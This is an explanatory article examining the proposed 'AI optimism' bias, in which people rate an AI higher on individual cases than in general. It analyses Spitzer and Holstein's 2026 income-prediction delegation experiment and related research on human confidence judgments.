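# The "AI optimism" bias: rating an AI higher on single cases than in general

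## What the claim says, and the ideas needed to judge it

"AI optimism" is a proposed bias in which people rate an AI system as more capable on the particular cases in front of them than they rated it in general. For example, a woman is about to work with a program that uses a person's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours to guess whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Before she starts, she says the program is probably right about two times in three. Then she looks at these facts for a series of people, one at a time, and for each person she puts the program's chance of being right at about three in four. She has seen none of the program's answers in the meantime, so she has no new evidence of its skill.

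In *Believing vs. Achieving*, published in March 2026, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) reported that people rate an AI higher on single cases than in general, and they named this pattern "AI optimism". The two researchers, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, recruited 240 US residents through the online platform Prolific. Participants who received no extra information rated an income-guessing AI at 64.9% on average beforehand and at 74.7% on the single cases. People also use "AI optimism" to mean hope about what AI will do for the world, but here it means only the difference between two opinions that one person holds about the same AI. Checking whether either opinion is accurate requires measuring the AI's performance separately.

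### The two ratings and the gap

The opinion stated beforehand is the general rating: how capable a person says the AI is at a kind of task, before seeing any particular case. Spitzer and Holstein call it the "general AI efficacy belief", borrowing "efficacy" from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used it for the capability to do what a task demands. Their participants had not watched the AI work, so the general rating is no track record, only a starting opinion. The case rating is how capable the person says the AI is on one particular case (the "instance-wise AI efficacy judgment"). The gap is the person's average case rating minus the general rating. For someone with a general rating *g* who then rates *n* cases at *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on:

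gap = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n* − *g*

Spitzer and Holstein call a positive gap AI optimism. The woman in the example has a gap of about 8 percentage points, from 67% to 75%.

Participants also rated their own ability in the same two ways, in general and on single cases. If these self-ratings rose as much on single cases as the AI ratings did, there would be little reason to look for a cause specific to AI.

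If both ratings estimate the chance that the AI is right, elementary probability gives a reason to expect no gap between them over a fair sample of cases. Suppose someone thinks the AI gets 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones right, and that half of all cases are easy. She should rate it at 70% in general (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50), and her case ratings over a fair sample will also average 70%. But if eight in ten of the cases she sees are easy, her case ratings will average 82% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50), which is a gap of 12 points even though she has made no mistake. Spitzer and Holstein drew each participant's twelve cases at random from a pool of sixty. This guards against a hand-picked set of easy cases, but participants may still have imagined harder cases than the ones they saw.

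The arithmetic also assumes that both ratings measure the same thing, which was not quite true in the experiment. The general rating came from how strongly participants agreed with three statements about the AI's ability and skills. The case rating came from a slider they moved to show how well "suited" the AI was to the task. Neither rating measured how often participants expected the AI to be right, so the example of the woman who thinks in chances of "two in three" is a simplification.

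### A positive gap in someone who underestimates the AI

Accuracy is the share of cases the AI gets right, and overestimation is believing that share to be higher than it is. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models a worker deciding what to leave to an AI, uses *p* for the AI's true chance of success and *p̂* for the chance the worker believes it to have. The worker overestimates the AI when *p̂* > *p*, for instance when she believes 0.7 and the truth is 0.65. Overestimation compares an opinion with a fact about the AI, while the gap between single-case and general ratings compares two opinions. An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. A man gives the income program a general rating of 60%, then sees five people.

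| Person shown | His case rating | The program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, 44, works 40 hours a week | 75% | Right |
| Shop assistant, 23, works 25 hours | 75% | Right |
| Electrician, 51, works 45 hours | 60% | Right |
| Lawyer, 36, works 55 hours | 80% | Wrong |
| Farm worker, 62, works 30 hours | 60% | Right |
| Average | 70% | 4 of 5 right (80%) |

His gap is +10 points, the same size as the one Spitzer and Holstein found. This "optimism" made his estimate more accurate, because the program is right 80% of the time and he underestimated it by 20 points before he began and by 10 points while looking at the cases.

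Now leave his ratings alone and change only the program's answers. If it gets three of the five right, his general rating was exact and his case ratings overestimate it by 10 points. If it gets two right, he overestimated it all along and the single cases made him worse. The gap is +10 every time. With these ratings the case average is the better estimate whenever accuracy lies above 65%, the point halfway between 60 and 70, and the general rating is the better one whenever accuracy lies below. Nobody can tell which from the ratings. (Five cases would be far too few to establish a real program's accuracy, of course.)

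Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If a well-calibrated person says 75% for each of a hundred cases, the AI will get about seventy-five of them right. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, separates calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's judgment distinguishes between levels of capability. The man in the table has poor resolution, since he gave his highest rating to the lawyer, the one case the program got wrong. If he had said 80% for all five people, his calibration would have been perfect, but he still wouldn't have known which case to handle himself. Because the gap is an average, it cannot reveal poor resolution.

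Spitzer and Holstein's wording blurs these distinctions. They write that participants without extra information "systematically overestimated AI capabilities" by about 10 percentage points, and they call the self-ratings "well-calibrated" because the general and case-by-case versions agreed. Both terms require a measure of actual performance, but the tests behind these statements only compare participants' opinions. The tests support only the claim that ratings of the AI differed between the two versions, while self-ratings, on average, did not.

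Some of their participants also received performance information, meaning figures on how often the AI is right, overall or for particular kinds of case. This can correct a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy. It can also shrink the gap between the two ratings merely by giving people one number to repeat in both.

### Handing a case over, or seeing the answer first

People can delegate a case to an AI or take its advice, and a case rating means something different in each situation. Delegating means handing over the case without first seeing the AI's answer, as when someone lets an AI agent book a flight unsupervised. With advice, the person sees the AI's answer and decides what to do with it, as when someone reads a chatbot's suggestion and then books the flight.

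In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched the same people do both in a trivia tournament that paired 23 experienced human players with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, any player, human or AI, could buzz in and answer at once, and a wrong answer could hurt the whole team. Teams therefore had to decide beforehand whether to mute an AI teammate. After the opening of a question about a large-headed man in a multi-colored top hat, one AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to have that AI muted for the rest of the game. In the other part, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations before choosing a final answer. Muted AIs still contributed in this part, so a team could sensibly refuse to let an AI act alone and still listen to it.

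Spitzer and Holstein studied delegation. For each case, participants rated the AI and themselves, then either handed the case to the AI or kept it. They never saw the AI's prediction, so their rating of the AI on each case was a forecast about an unseen answer. When people can see the AI's answer, they can compare it with their own, and their rating of the AI will partly reflect whether the two answers match. Spitzer and Holstein write that their findings can also be transferred to settings where the AI gives advice. That may be right, but it is a conjecture, because their experiment had no advice condition.

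### Over-reliance, automation bias and overtrust

Three older ideas sit close to AI optimism, and it is easy to slide from a positive gap to any of them.

Over-reliance is following AI advice, or handing over a case, when the AI is wrong and the person could have done better. Researchers disagree about the last condition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person's own first answer was also wrong. Another ten look at whether the person switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. The remaining two use a finer scheme that sorts the AI's influence into beneficial and detrimental kinds. The second method is closer to the definition given here, since a person who would have been wrong anyway lost nothing by following the advice, but it requires researchers to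 find out what each person would have answered alone.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat its errors. These include problems a person misses because the machine raised no alarm. In an experiment with prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to give an alert than when they worked without it. The EU's AI Act uses the term more loosely. The European Commission's *Article 14* text describes automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which doesn't separate relying on a system from relying on it too much.

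Overtrust is trusting a system more than its performance warrants. Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. One can occur without the other. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

None of these follows from a positive gap alone. Overtrust requires a comparison with the system's real performance, and the man in the table trusted the program too little. Automation bias concerns whether a person checks an AI's output, which two ratings of the AI don't measure. Over-reliance requires a person to rely on the AI in a case it gets wrong. If the man rates himself at 90% on every case and judges all five himself, his gap is still +10 points, but he has never relied on the program. If he instead hands over all five, he over-relies on the program in the lawyer's case at most, and only if he would have judged the lawyer's income correctly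 himself. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds broad agreement among definitions that over-reliance grows out of trust or expectations misaligned between a user and a system, whereas a gap is a mismatch between two expectations held by the same user.

People can also over-rely on an AI without overestimating it. In the baseline model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the worker knows the AI's true success rate and sometimes still delegates more than is good for the quality of the work. Overestimating the AI makes this worse in the model, which is a reason to care whether people rate it too highly on single cases. But the worker in the model acts on one belief about the AI, so rating it higher on a case than in general matters there only if the belief she acts on ends up above the truth.

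The gap has several possible explanations. It may be specific to AI, reflecting, for example, people's beliefs about how accurate machines are. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports experiments in which such beliefs influenced how much confidence people attributed to an AI. Alternatively, people may rate any helper, human or machine, higher on a concrete example than in the abstract. The gap may also be a product of the questionnaire, in which one kind of question came before the task and another kind during it. On an opposing view, people who accept AI in general usually become warier of it when a particular case is at stake.

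## The experiment that named the bias

Spitzer and Holstein had 240 participants do the same job with the same program, and varied only what they showed them beforehand. Sixty people got no extra information, and three other groups of sixty got charts about incomes, the program's accuracy, or both. The median participant finished in about 20 minutes.

### The job and the program

Participants judged the incomes of real people whose records come from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to millions of households each year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) turned the survey into a standard exercise for prediction programs, which use ten facts about each person to predict whether that person's income is above $50,000. They kept this threshold from an older exercise that used 1994 data, so that researchers could replace the old exercise with the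 new one.

Different programs perform similarly on this exercise. On data from 2018, Ding and colleagues found that always giving the more common answer was right 63.1% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was right 77.1% of the time, and gradient-boosted trees, a more powerful method, only 79.7%. Spitzer and Holstein used a single decision tree, a program that sorts people by a series of simple questions, such as whether they work more than 40 hours a week or have a degree, and then makes a prediction. They trained it on 70% of about 1.6 million records, and it was right on 77% of the rest. That is respectable for this exercise, but the tree still got nearly one person in four wrong.

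Participants saw only four of the ten facts, to avoid overloading them. The researchers trained a decision tree and kept the four facts that contributed most to its predictions. The task is still hard. In a pre-test, people judged 57% of incomes correctly, according to *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024), an earlier paper by Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues. If the pre-test cases resembled the survey as a whole, those people would have done better by always giving the more common answer.

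The earlier paper also helps date the experiment. Its 240 participants match those of the 2026 paper down to the average age (39.4) and the median completion time (20.42 minutes), so they are almost certainly the same people. The earlier paper came out in January 2024, so the ratings reflect what people thought of AI by then, more than two years before "AI optimism" got its name.

### The session, step by step

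After an introduction to the task, the three groups with charts studied them for at least a minute. The data group's charts showed how income varies with the facts on each record, for instance what share of people with a master's degree earn more than $50,000. The performance group's charts showed how the program's accuracy varies with the same facts, for instance how often it is right about people with a master's degree. The last group saw both. Everyone with charts answered two comprehension questions, and the researchers kept only people who got at least one right. Of the 180 they kept, 176 got both right.

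Participants gave their general ratings only after that, so the ratings were based on different knowledge in different groups. People in the no-information group were rating a program they had barely heard of, while those in the performance group had just studied its success rates.

Participants then went through the twelve cases. For each one, they moved a slider for themselves and a slider for the program, then chose whether to hand the case over or keep it. They had to spend at least ten seconds on each case, and those with charts could reopen them at any time. Since they saw neither the program's predictions nor the results of their own choices, they learned nothing about how often the program was right. They may have learned something about the task, because reading a few records gives a better idea of what the program has to work with than reading only a description.

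After making all twelve choices, participants went through the same records again and judged every income themselves, including those they had handed over. The researchers could then see how each person would have done alone.

Participants earned £2.25, plus up to £1.20 in bonuses: five pence for each good choice in the first round and five pence for each income they judged correctly in the second. A choice was good if the participant handed over a case that the program got right, or kept a case that they got right themselves. The bonuses gave participants a reason to choose carefully between themselves and the program, but they earned nothing for an accurate rating.

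Few participants knew much about judging incomes or about AI. On average, they rated their familiarity with judging incomes 2.5 on a six-point scale and their knowledge of AI 2.6 on a five-point scale. Neither rating differed significantly between the groups.

### What the questions asked

For the general rating, participants rated their agreement with three statements about the AI on a seven-point scale from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly Agree". The statements were "I am confident in the AI's ability to do the task," "The AI has the required skills for the task," and "I am convinced of the AI's capabilities to perform the task." Spitzer and Holstein adapted them from a 1995 questionnaire by the management researcher Gretchen Spreitzer on how empowered employees feel at work. Spreitzer's statements are about one's own competence, and participants also rated themselves on statements of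 that kind, such as "I have mastered the skills necessary for the task."

Participants gave the case rating by answering one question, "How well is the AI suited to solve this task?", on a slider from "0% (not at all)" to "100% (well suited)". They answered the same question about themselves on a second slider. The general rating used a seven-point agreement scale, so it has to be converted to a percentage before it can be subtracted from the case rating.

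### The model behind the numbers

Spitzer and Holstein describe a case rating as a mixture of what a person already thinks of the AI and what the particular case suggests:

case rating = *α* × general rating + (1 − *α*) × *f*(case)

Here *f*(case) is the rating that the facts on the record would produce by themselves, and *α* is the weight of the person's general opinion, which the researchers call its anchoring effect. Suppose a woman rates the program at 60% in general, and a record that looks straightforward would by itself lead her to say 80%. If *α* is 0.5, she will say 70%. If *α* is 1, she will say 60% for every record, and if *α* is 0, her general opinion has no influence. The same equation, with its own *α* and *f*, describes the self-ratings.

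They call the case rating minus the general rating the discrepancy, so a person's gap is the average of the discrepancies over the twelve cases. (The model also has an equation that relates the discrepancies to the choice of handing a case over.) Putting the first equation into the second gives a result that the researchers do not spell out:

discrepancy = (1 − *α*) × (*f*(case) − general rating)

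So the gap is positive only if the cases, taken by themselves, suggest a higher rating than the person's general opinion. A heavier anchor makes the gap smaller. In the example, the woman's gap is 10 points with an *α* of 0.5, and it would be 4 points with an *α* of 0.8.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes general beliefs as persistent anchors "leading to" AI optimism. In the researchers' model, anchoring reduces optimism. Whatever raises the case ratings must be in *f*, which the model does not specify. The model describes the puzzle clearly, but it does not explain why concrete cases should make the program look better.

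### The ratings in the four groups

| Group | General rating | Average case rating | Gap, in points | Effect size (*d*) | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 64.9% | 74.7% | +9.8 | 0.59 | below 0.001 |
| Data information | 71.4% | 77.9% | +6.5 | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| Performance information | 72.0% | 75.0% | +3.0 | 0.19 | 0.151 |
| Both | 71.5% | 79.9% | +8.5 | 0.49 | below 0.001 |

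(In the last row, the rounded averages differ by 8.4 points, while the researchers report a gap of 8.5.)

The *p*-value is the probability of an average gap at least this far from zero if there were no real gap. Spitzer and Holstein ran four such tests on the AI ratings, so they corrected the *p*-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three groups have a gap. The performance group may have none, mainly because it rated the AI 7 points higher in general than the no-information group did, while the two groups' case ratings were almost the same.

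The effect size *d* is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how much they vary between participants. For the no-information group, a *d* of 0.59 implies a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is large compared with the average gap of 9.8. The gaps in this group roughly followed a bell curve, so about 28% of its participants probably showed no AI optimism (a gap of zero or less), even though the bias was strongest in this group.

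The paper's text puts the case ratings between 68% and 75%, but the averages in its figure, which the table above uses, range from 74.7% to 79.9%. The figure is almost certainly right. People who start at 71.5% and have a gap of 8.5 points must end up at about 80%, which is outside the text's range. Averages calculated from the regression results, which come from the same ratings, also match those in the figure to within a tenth of a point.

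### The same people's ratings of themselves

Participants rated themselves about the same on the cases as in general. The no-information group rated itself 2.7 points higher on the cases. The other three groups rated themselves lower on the cases, by 1.2 points with data information, 1.5 with performance information and 1.0 with both. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero (the corrected *p*-values are all above 0.65).

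This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that the gap has something to do with the AI, since participants rated themselves and the program at the same two moments and on the same two scales. It is weaker than it looks, though, because the tests compare the gaps with zero rather than with each other. Based on the reported statistics, the no-information group's 95% confidence intervals are about −2 to +7 points for the self-rating gap and +6 to +14 for the AI gap, which overlap slightly. The two gaps likely do differ, but the true difference could be much smaller than the 7 points between their averages.

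The starting points also deserve a look. From the reported gap and the regression results one can work out that the no-information group rated itself at about 72% in general and 75% on the cases. It rated the AI at 65% in general and, again, 75% on the cases. In other words, these people considered themselves better than the program when they thought about the task in the abstract, and its equal once they had a person's record in front of them. One could call that optimism about the AI, or one could say that the program lost a handicap. (Both self-ratings are well above the 57% of incomes that people judged correctly in the pre-test, although a rating of how suited one is to a task isn't quite a forecast of one's score.)

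Ratings of the AI also varied less from one case to the next. A participant's twelve ratings of the program had an average standard deviation of 8.4 points, compared with 11.6 for the twelve self-ratings, and the AI ratings varied less in all four groups. Spitzer and Holstein take this to mean that people adjust their view of themselves more flexibly to each case. That is plausible, since people know more about their own strengths than about those of a program they have just encountered. Participants may also have moved the AI slider with less thought.

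The low variation indicates that most participants rated the program somewhat higher on most of the records than they had in general, rather than much higher on a few. A participant who kept most records at her general rating of 65% and gave 100% to the few that looked very easy would have to do so for three or four of the twelve to average 75%. Her ratings would then have a standard deviation of about 16 points, while the average standard deviation in the no-information group was 9.4.

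### How well the general rating predicts the case ratings

To find out how much of a person's general opinion carries over to the cases, Spitzer and Holstein fitted a regression line for each group, predicting participants' average case ratings from their general ratings. In the no-information group, the slope is 0.470 for the AI ratings and 0.552 for the self-ratings, both clearly above zero. If two people in this group differ by 10 points in their general ratings of the AI, their average case ratings of it should differ by about 5.

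The full line for the AI is more informative than the slope alone:

average case rating = 44.2 + 0.470 × general rating

On this line, someone who gave the program 50% in general would give it about 68% on the cases, a gap of 18 points. The gap shrinks to about 10 points for someone who started at 65% and disappears at 83%. Someone who started at 95% would drop to 89%. AI optimism is concentrated among people who started with a low or middling opinion of the program, while those who started with a very high one tended to rate it slightly lower on the cases. In the model's terms, if the cases suggest the same rating to everyone, *α* is 0.47 and that rating is about 83%.

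Self-ratings follow a similar line, with the gap changing from positive to negative at about 78%. The group's average general self-rating, 72%, was already near that point, whereas its general rating of the AI was 18 points below the point where the AI's gap changes sign. The AI's rating therefore had more room to rise, which matters when comparing the two gaps.

Part of the pattern would appear in any pair of imperfect measurements. A person whose general rating is unusually low partly by chance (she misread a statement, say, or was in a bad mood) will tend to give a more ordinary answer the next time. This regression toward the mean pulls low ratings up and high ratings down. That flattens the slope, so 0.470 may understate how closely the two opinions are connected. Regression toward the mean can't by itself raise the whole group's average, so it doesn't account for the 9.8 points.

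The slope is also not enough evidence to call the general rating an "anchor." In a typical anchoring experiment, researchers give people a starting number, often an arbitrary one, and test whether it pulls their later estimates toward it. Here people supplied the number themselves. Someone who thinks well of computers will rate the program highly both before and during the task, even if the first rating has no influence on the second. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could randomly raise or lower some participants' general ratings and check whether their case ratings follow.

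Information weakened the link between people's general opinion of the AI and their ratings of it on the cases. The slope was 0.44 in the data group, 0.23 in the performance group and 0.10 in the group with both kinds of charts. Only the last is significantly lower than the slope without information (a drop of 0.367, *p* = 0.007). The slopes for self-ratings did not change significantly in any group. With both kinds of charts, a person's general opinion of the AI barely predicted how they would rate it on the cases. Yet on average this group still rated the AI 8.5 points higher on the cases than in general, a gap nearly as large as that of the group with no charts.

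General ratings and group membership together account for only 21.9% of the variation between participants in their case ratings of the AI, and 34.9% in their case ratings of themselves.

### Limits the researchers state

Spitzer and Holstein call their findings exploratory, and the history of the data supports that. *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* set out four hypotheses for the experiment, all about whether and how information improves the joint performance of person and program. None concerned a difference between general and case ratings, and the paper's account of the procedure does not mention the general ratings. Researchers who look at many patterns will find some by chance, and correcting for four tests does not correct for other comparisons they might have made. The pattern may still be real, and a new sample would be the natural way to check.

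The two researchers also point out that they studied one task with one simple model. A decision tree always gives the same answer for the same record, and its accuracy on a given kind of person is stable enough to chart. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and nobody can chart its accuracy across everything people use it for. The researchers think people may form general opinions of such systems differently and apply them differently to particular cases, and they leave open whether AI optimism would appear at all. They also name tasks, including medical diagnosis and creative work, that may be too unlike income classification for the results to transfer.

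Finally, they note that twelve cases without feedback give people little experience with an AI. People who use a program at work eventually learn about some of its mistakes and can base their general opinion on its track record. Spitzer and Holstein suggest following users over a longer period to see whether the gap persists once they have that experience.

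## Two explanations: something about AI, or something about single cases

People may rate an AI higher on single cases because of something they believe about AI, or because almost any helper looks more capable on a single case. The first explanation fits the experiment's self-ratings, which did not change while ratings of the program rose. Decades of research with quiz questions give the second some support, but people in that research, unlike those in the experiment, rated themselves higher on single questions than overall.

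### Three mechanisms that Spitzer and Holstein propose

Spitzer and Holstein suggest three "likely" causes of AI optimism, one of which is the vividness of a case. In what psychologists call the availability heuristic, people judge something by whatever comes to mind most easily. A record about a lawyer who works 55 hours a week gives the participant telling details, which may make the program's abilities seem more relevant than they did in a bare description of the task.

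The two researchers also point to psychological distance. According to construal level theory, people picture distant things abstractly and near things concretely. A case on the screen is near, so it feels more "solvable", and a program that might solve it looks more capable. Finally, they suggest that someone deciding whether to delegate a single case has stopped asking how good the AI is in general. She may be looking for reasons to hand the case over, which could raise her rating.

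The experiment didn't test any of this. Every participant saw the same kind of record and chose between themselves and the program each time, so there was no comparison group that saw duller records or had no choice to make.

Vividness and distance also aren't specific to AI. The lawyer's hours are just as vivid to someone rating herself, and if the case feels solvable, she should feel able to solve it. Justifying a choice does affect the two ratings differently, because a reason to hand over a case is a reason to rate the program above oneself. But someone who would rather keep the case has just as much reason to rate the program low. This mechanism produces a positive average gap only if people were leaning toward handing over the case when they set the sliders.

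The steadiness of the AI ratings is also evidence against the vividness explanation. If the telling details in a record raised the program's ratings, the ratings should have jumped on the records with the most telling details, but they rose somewhat on most records. Distance could explain this pattern better, because all twelve records were equally near.

### How sure an AI seems of its answers

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming provide better evidence that people treat AI differently in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, which reports seven preregistered experiments. In the first, 113 people tried to spot which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then watched "another person" and a "robot" do the same. They rated how confident the person or robot seemed in each choice, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both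 sets of answers and response times from the same human data, so the person and the robot performed alike. Participants still rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46.

The difference remained when a "computer algorithm" with no picture replaced the robot (57 against 48). It was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had more people (63 against 59), and it disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face (70 for both). In another experiment, participants gave an answer and then saw one from an algorithm or another person. They changed their minds more often when an algorithm disagreed with them than when a person did.

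Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people see an AI as more confident when they believe it is more accurate. They showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then set the accuracy of both to 65% and asked how confident each seemed. Participants rated the confidence of the previously more accurate algorithm at 59 and the other at 55. So beliefs about accuracy influence how people see single decisions, although a 25-point difference in past accuracy changed the ratings by less than 4 points.

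These results make a fairly strong case that AI optimism is about AI. People probably expect computers to be good at guessing incomes from survey records. When asked about "the AI" in general, participants may have thought of its reputation for mistakes. Seeing a record full of ages and working hours may then have reminded them that computers are good with data. The AI's lead in apparent confidence was also largest early on and faded as people watched it work. Spitzer and Holstein's participants never saw the AI answer, so they saw nothing that could have weakened a favorable first impression.

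The two sets of experiments measured different things, though. Colombatto and Fleming asked how sure an agent seemed of an answer already on the screen, and an agent can seem sure and be wrong. They collected no general rating beforehand, so they could not report a gap between that and the single-case ratings. The AI's advantage also extended beyond single decisions. When participants judged overall competence at the end, they again favored the AI over the person in every experiment that compared the two, except the one about emotions.

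A belief about accuracy also can't create a gap by itself, because it should affect both ratings equally. A gap requires something else that affects only the ratings of single decisions. Colombatto and Fleming suspect there is such an effect. People presumably expect humans to be better at reading faces, yet participants did not see the human as more confident on that task, so a general tendency to see AI as confident may have made up the difference. But they also suggest that participants may have simply gone by response times on the emotion task, which were the same for both agents.

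### Confidence in single answers and in totals

Psychologists have long known of a similar gap in people's opinions of themselves. According to *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996), the psychologist R. S. May first reported it in the 1980s. Her students answered 72% of a set of psychology questions correctly. Their confidence in single answers averaged 81%, but their estimates of the share they had got right averaged 63%.

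Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, named this the confidence-frequency effect and proposed a theory to explain it. They asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions, such as whether the zipper dates from before or after 1920, and 300 questions about which of two West German cities has more people. The researchers drew the cities at random from all those with more than 100,000 people, but the general-knowledge questions were a typical quiz selection that included hard and misleading items. After each answer, the students stated their confidence, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. After every 50 answers, they estimated how many of the 50 were right. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 97 new students, and the table shows the results for those who also made these estimates.

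| Questions | Actually right | Average confidence | Estimated total | Confidence minus total, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, first experiment | 53% | 67% | 51% | 16 |
| Cities, first experiment | 72% | 71% | 53% | 18 |
| General knowledge, second experiment | 57% | 71% | 52% | 19 |
| Cities, second experiment | 75% | 79% | 64% | 16 |

The difference is larger than the 9.8 points of AI optimism and hardly depends on the kind of question. But the kind of question does affect whether the confidence or the estimated totals are accurate. On general knowledge questions, the estimated totals were close to the truth and the confidence was too high. On the city questions, the confidence was about right and the totals were much too low.

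Gigerenzer and his colleagues explain this by what people think about when they answer. When asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn is larger, a student thinks of German cities and looks for a clue, such as whether only one of the two has a team in the top soccer league. In 91% of such pairs, the city with the team was larger, so a student who relies on this clue can be about 91% confident. When asked how many of 50 questions she got right, she thinks of how she usually does on quizzes. The researchers compare her to a wine taster whose friend likes to pour unusual bottles, and who can be fairly confident about each glass while still expecting to be wrong quite often.

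The idea also applies to an AI. Before the task, a participant rating the program can only think about how well AI tends to work. When she sees a lawyer's record, she thinks about what lawyers earn. If most lawyers earn more than $50,000, a program given this one's occupation should get the answer right. The two ratings draw on different memories, so they need not agree.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also tested whether the effect came from using different scales, since confidence ratings started at 50% while the totals could go down to zero. In the second experiment, half the students could state any confidence from 0% to 100%. They chose values below 50% for only 1.1% of their answers, and the effect remained. It shrank by about 12 points when students estimated a total after every two answers instead of every 50, presumably because they still remembered how confident they had been. An effect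 caused only by different scales should not depend on the length of the series.

The students saw no contradiction. Sixty-seven of the 97 estimated that some of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were wrong. When the researchers asked about this, most explained that they had been sure of each answer but knew some would turn out wrong, and couldn't tell which.

### Strength of evidence and the inside view

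*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) offers a related account. It separates the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. Three ecstatic restaurant reviews are strong evidence with little weight, while five hundred mildly favorable ones have less strength but much more weight. According to the summary in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001), people attend too much to strength and too little to weight.

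Griffin and Tversky's example, which Brenner and colleagues quote, is a sportscaster who compares the two teams when predicting one game, but is more likely to consider how hard games are to predict and how he has done before when estimating how many he will get right this season. A participant looking at the lawyer's record might likewise see strong evidence of a high income and forget how unreliable such guesses are. But then ratings of the program should vary widely with the records, high for the lawyer and low for someone whose facts point both ways. The AI ratings were steadier than the self-ratings, so this explanation fits them rather poorly.

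Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), describe a tendency to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of past ones. They call this the inside view, and they argue that it makes forecasts too optimistic because people base them on plans and scenarios. The outside view starts instead from how similar attempts have turned out. In an account in *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman recalls a colleague, Seymour, who compared their team with others. The resulting forecast was grim, and the team's own turned out to be "not even close". (Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast a fluke and rests his case for the method on general grounds.)

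Someone reading a record may similarly imagine the program using the occupation and then the hours to reach the right answer, without imagining how it could fail. But participants in the income experiment weren't planning anything, and those without charts had no past results to neglect. The inside view also applies most naturally to people's own projects, yet the experiment found no optimism in people's ratings of themselves.

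### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

Much of the confidence-frequency effect may come from how people add up their answers. Fleisig and Zakay (2014), in *The confidence-frequency effect*, gave 40 students 40 two-choice questions and found the usual gap. The students' confidence in each answer averaged 76.9%, but they estimated that they had got 57.3% right in total. They actually got 70.9% right. Fleisig and Zakay then asked them how they had arrived at the total. Many had counted the answers they were sure of, added about half of their guesses, and ignored the answers in between. Suppose someone is sure of three answers out of ten, guesses four, and feels 70% confident about the other three. She adds three and two to estimate five right, although her average confidence is 71%.

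The 29 students who worked from their single answers in a similar way had a gap of 23 points. The 11 who went by a general impression, or guessed, had a gap of 11 points. Nobody can count answers before the first question, so any part of the gap that comes from counting cannot explain AI optimism. A general rating given in advance is more like the impressions of those 11 students. Their gap is close in size to AI optimism, but 11 people is a very small sample. Fleisig and Zakay also report that an earlier study by Dale Griffin and Roger Buehler (1999) found only a minimal gap among people who based their totals on how hard the test felt and how they had done on similar tests.

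The effect can also reverse. In an experiment that Fleisig and Zakay describe, Varda Liberman (2004) reminded some participants that their estimate should be at least 50%, because random guessing would get about half the questions right. Their estimated totals were then higher than their average confidence. If one sentence of instruction can reverse the effect, it is a poor basis for a general law that single cases look better than totals.

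### Judgments about other people

In the quiz experiments, people judged their own answers, whereas participants in the income experiment rated something other than themselves. Participants in Brenner and colleagues' study made predictions about strangers, which is closer to the income experiment. Brenner and colleagues were responding to Gigerenzer, who argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that many apparent errors vanish once researchers distinguish single cases from relative frequencies.

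At Stanford, 206 students described their own personalities and answered 78 two-choice questions, such as whether they enjoy gambling, or whether they would rather be an accountant or a social worker. Another 39 students then received a short personality profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive". Half of them predicted how one randomly chosen person with that profile had answered and stated their confidence. The others estimated what percentage of all students with the profile had given the more common answer.

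The two groups gave practically the same numbers. For one profile they differed significantly on 8 of the 78 questions and for another on 10, which is about what chance would produce at the lenient threshold the researchers used. Both groups were overconfident, with average estimates of 72.1% and an accuracy of 59.6%. Brenner and colleagues conclude that confidence in single answers and estimated totals differ in the quiz experiments because people base them on different evidence. Here everyone had the same profile to go on, and the difference disappeared. (Tversky worked on this study too, so it is not an independent test of his and Griffin's account.)

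The result is less decisive for AI optimism than it may appear, because even the students who estimated percentages answered one question at a time, with the gambling question in front of them. None of them rated in advance how predictable people are in general, which would be the closest equivalent to a general rating of an AI.

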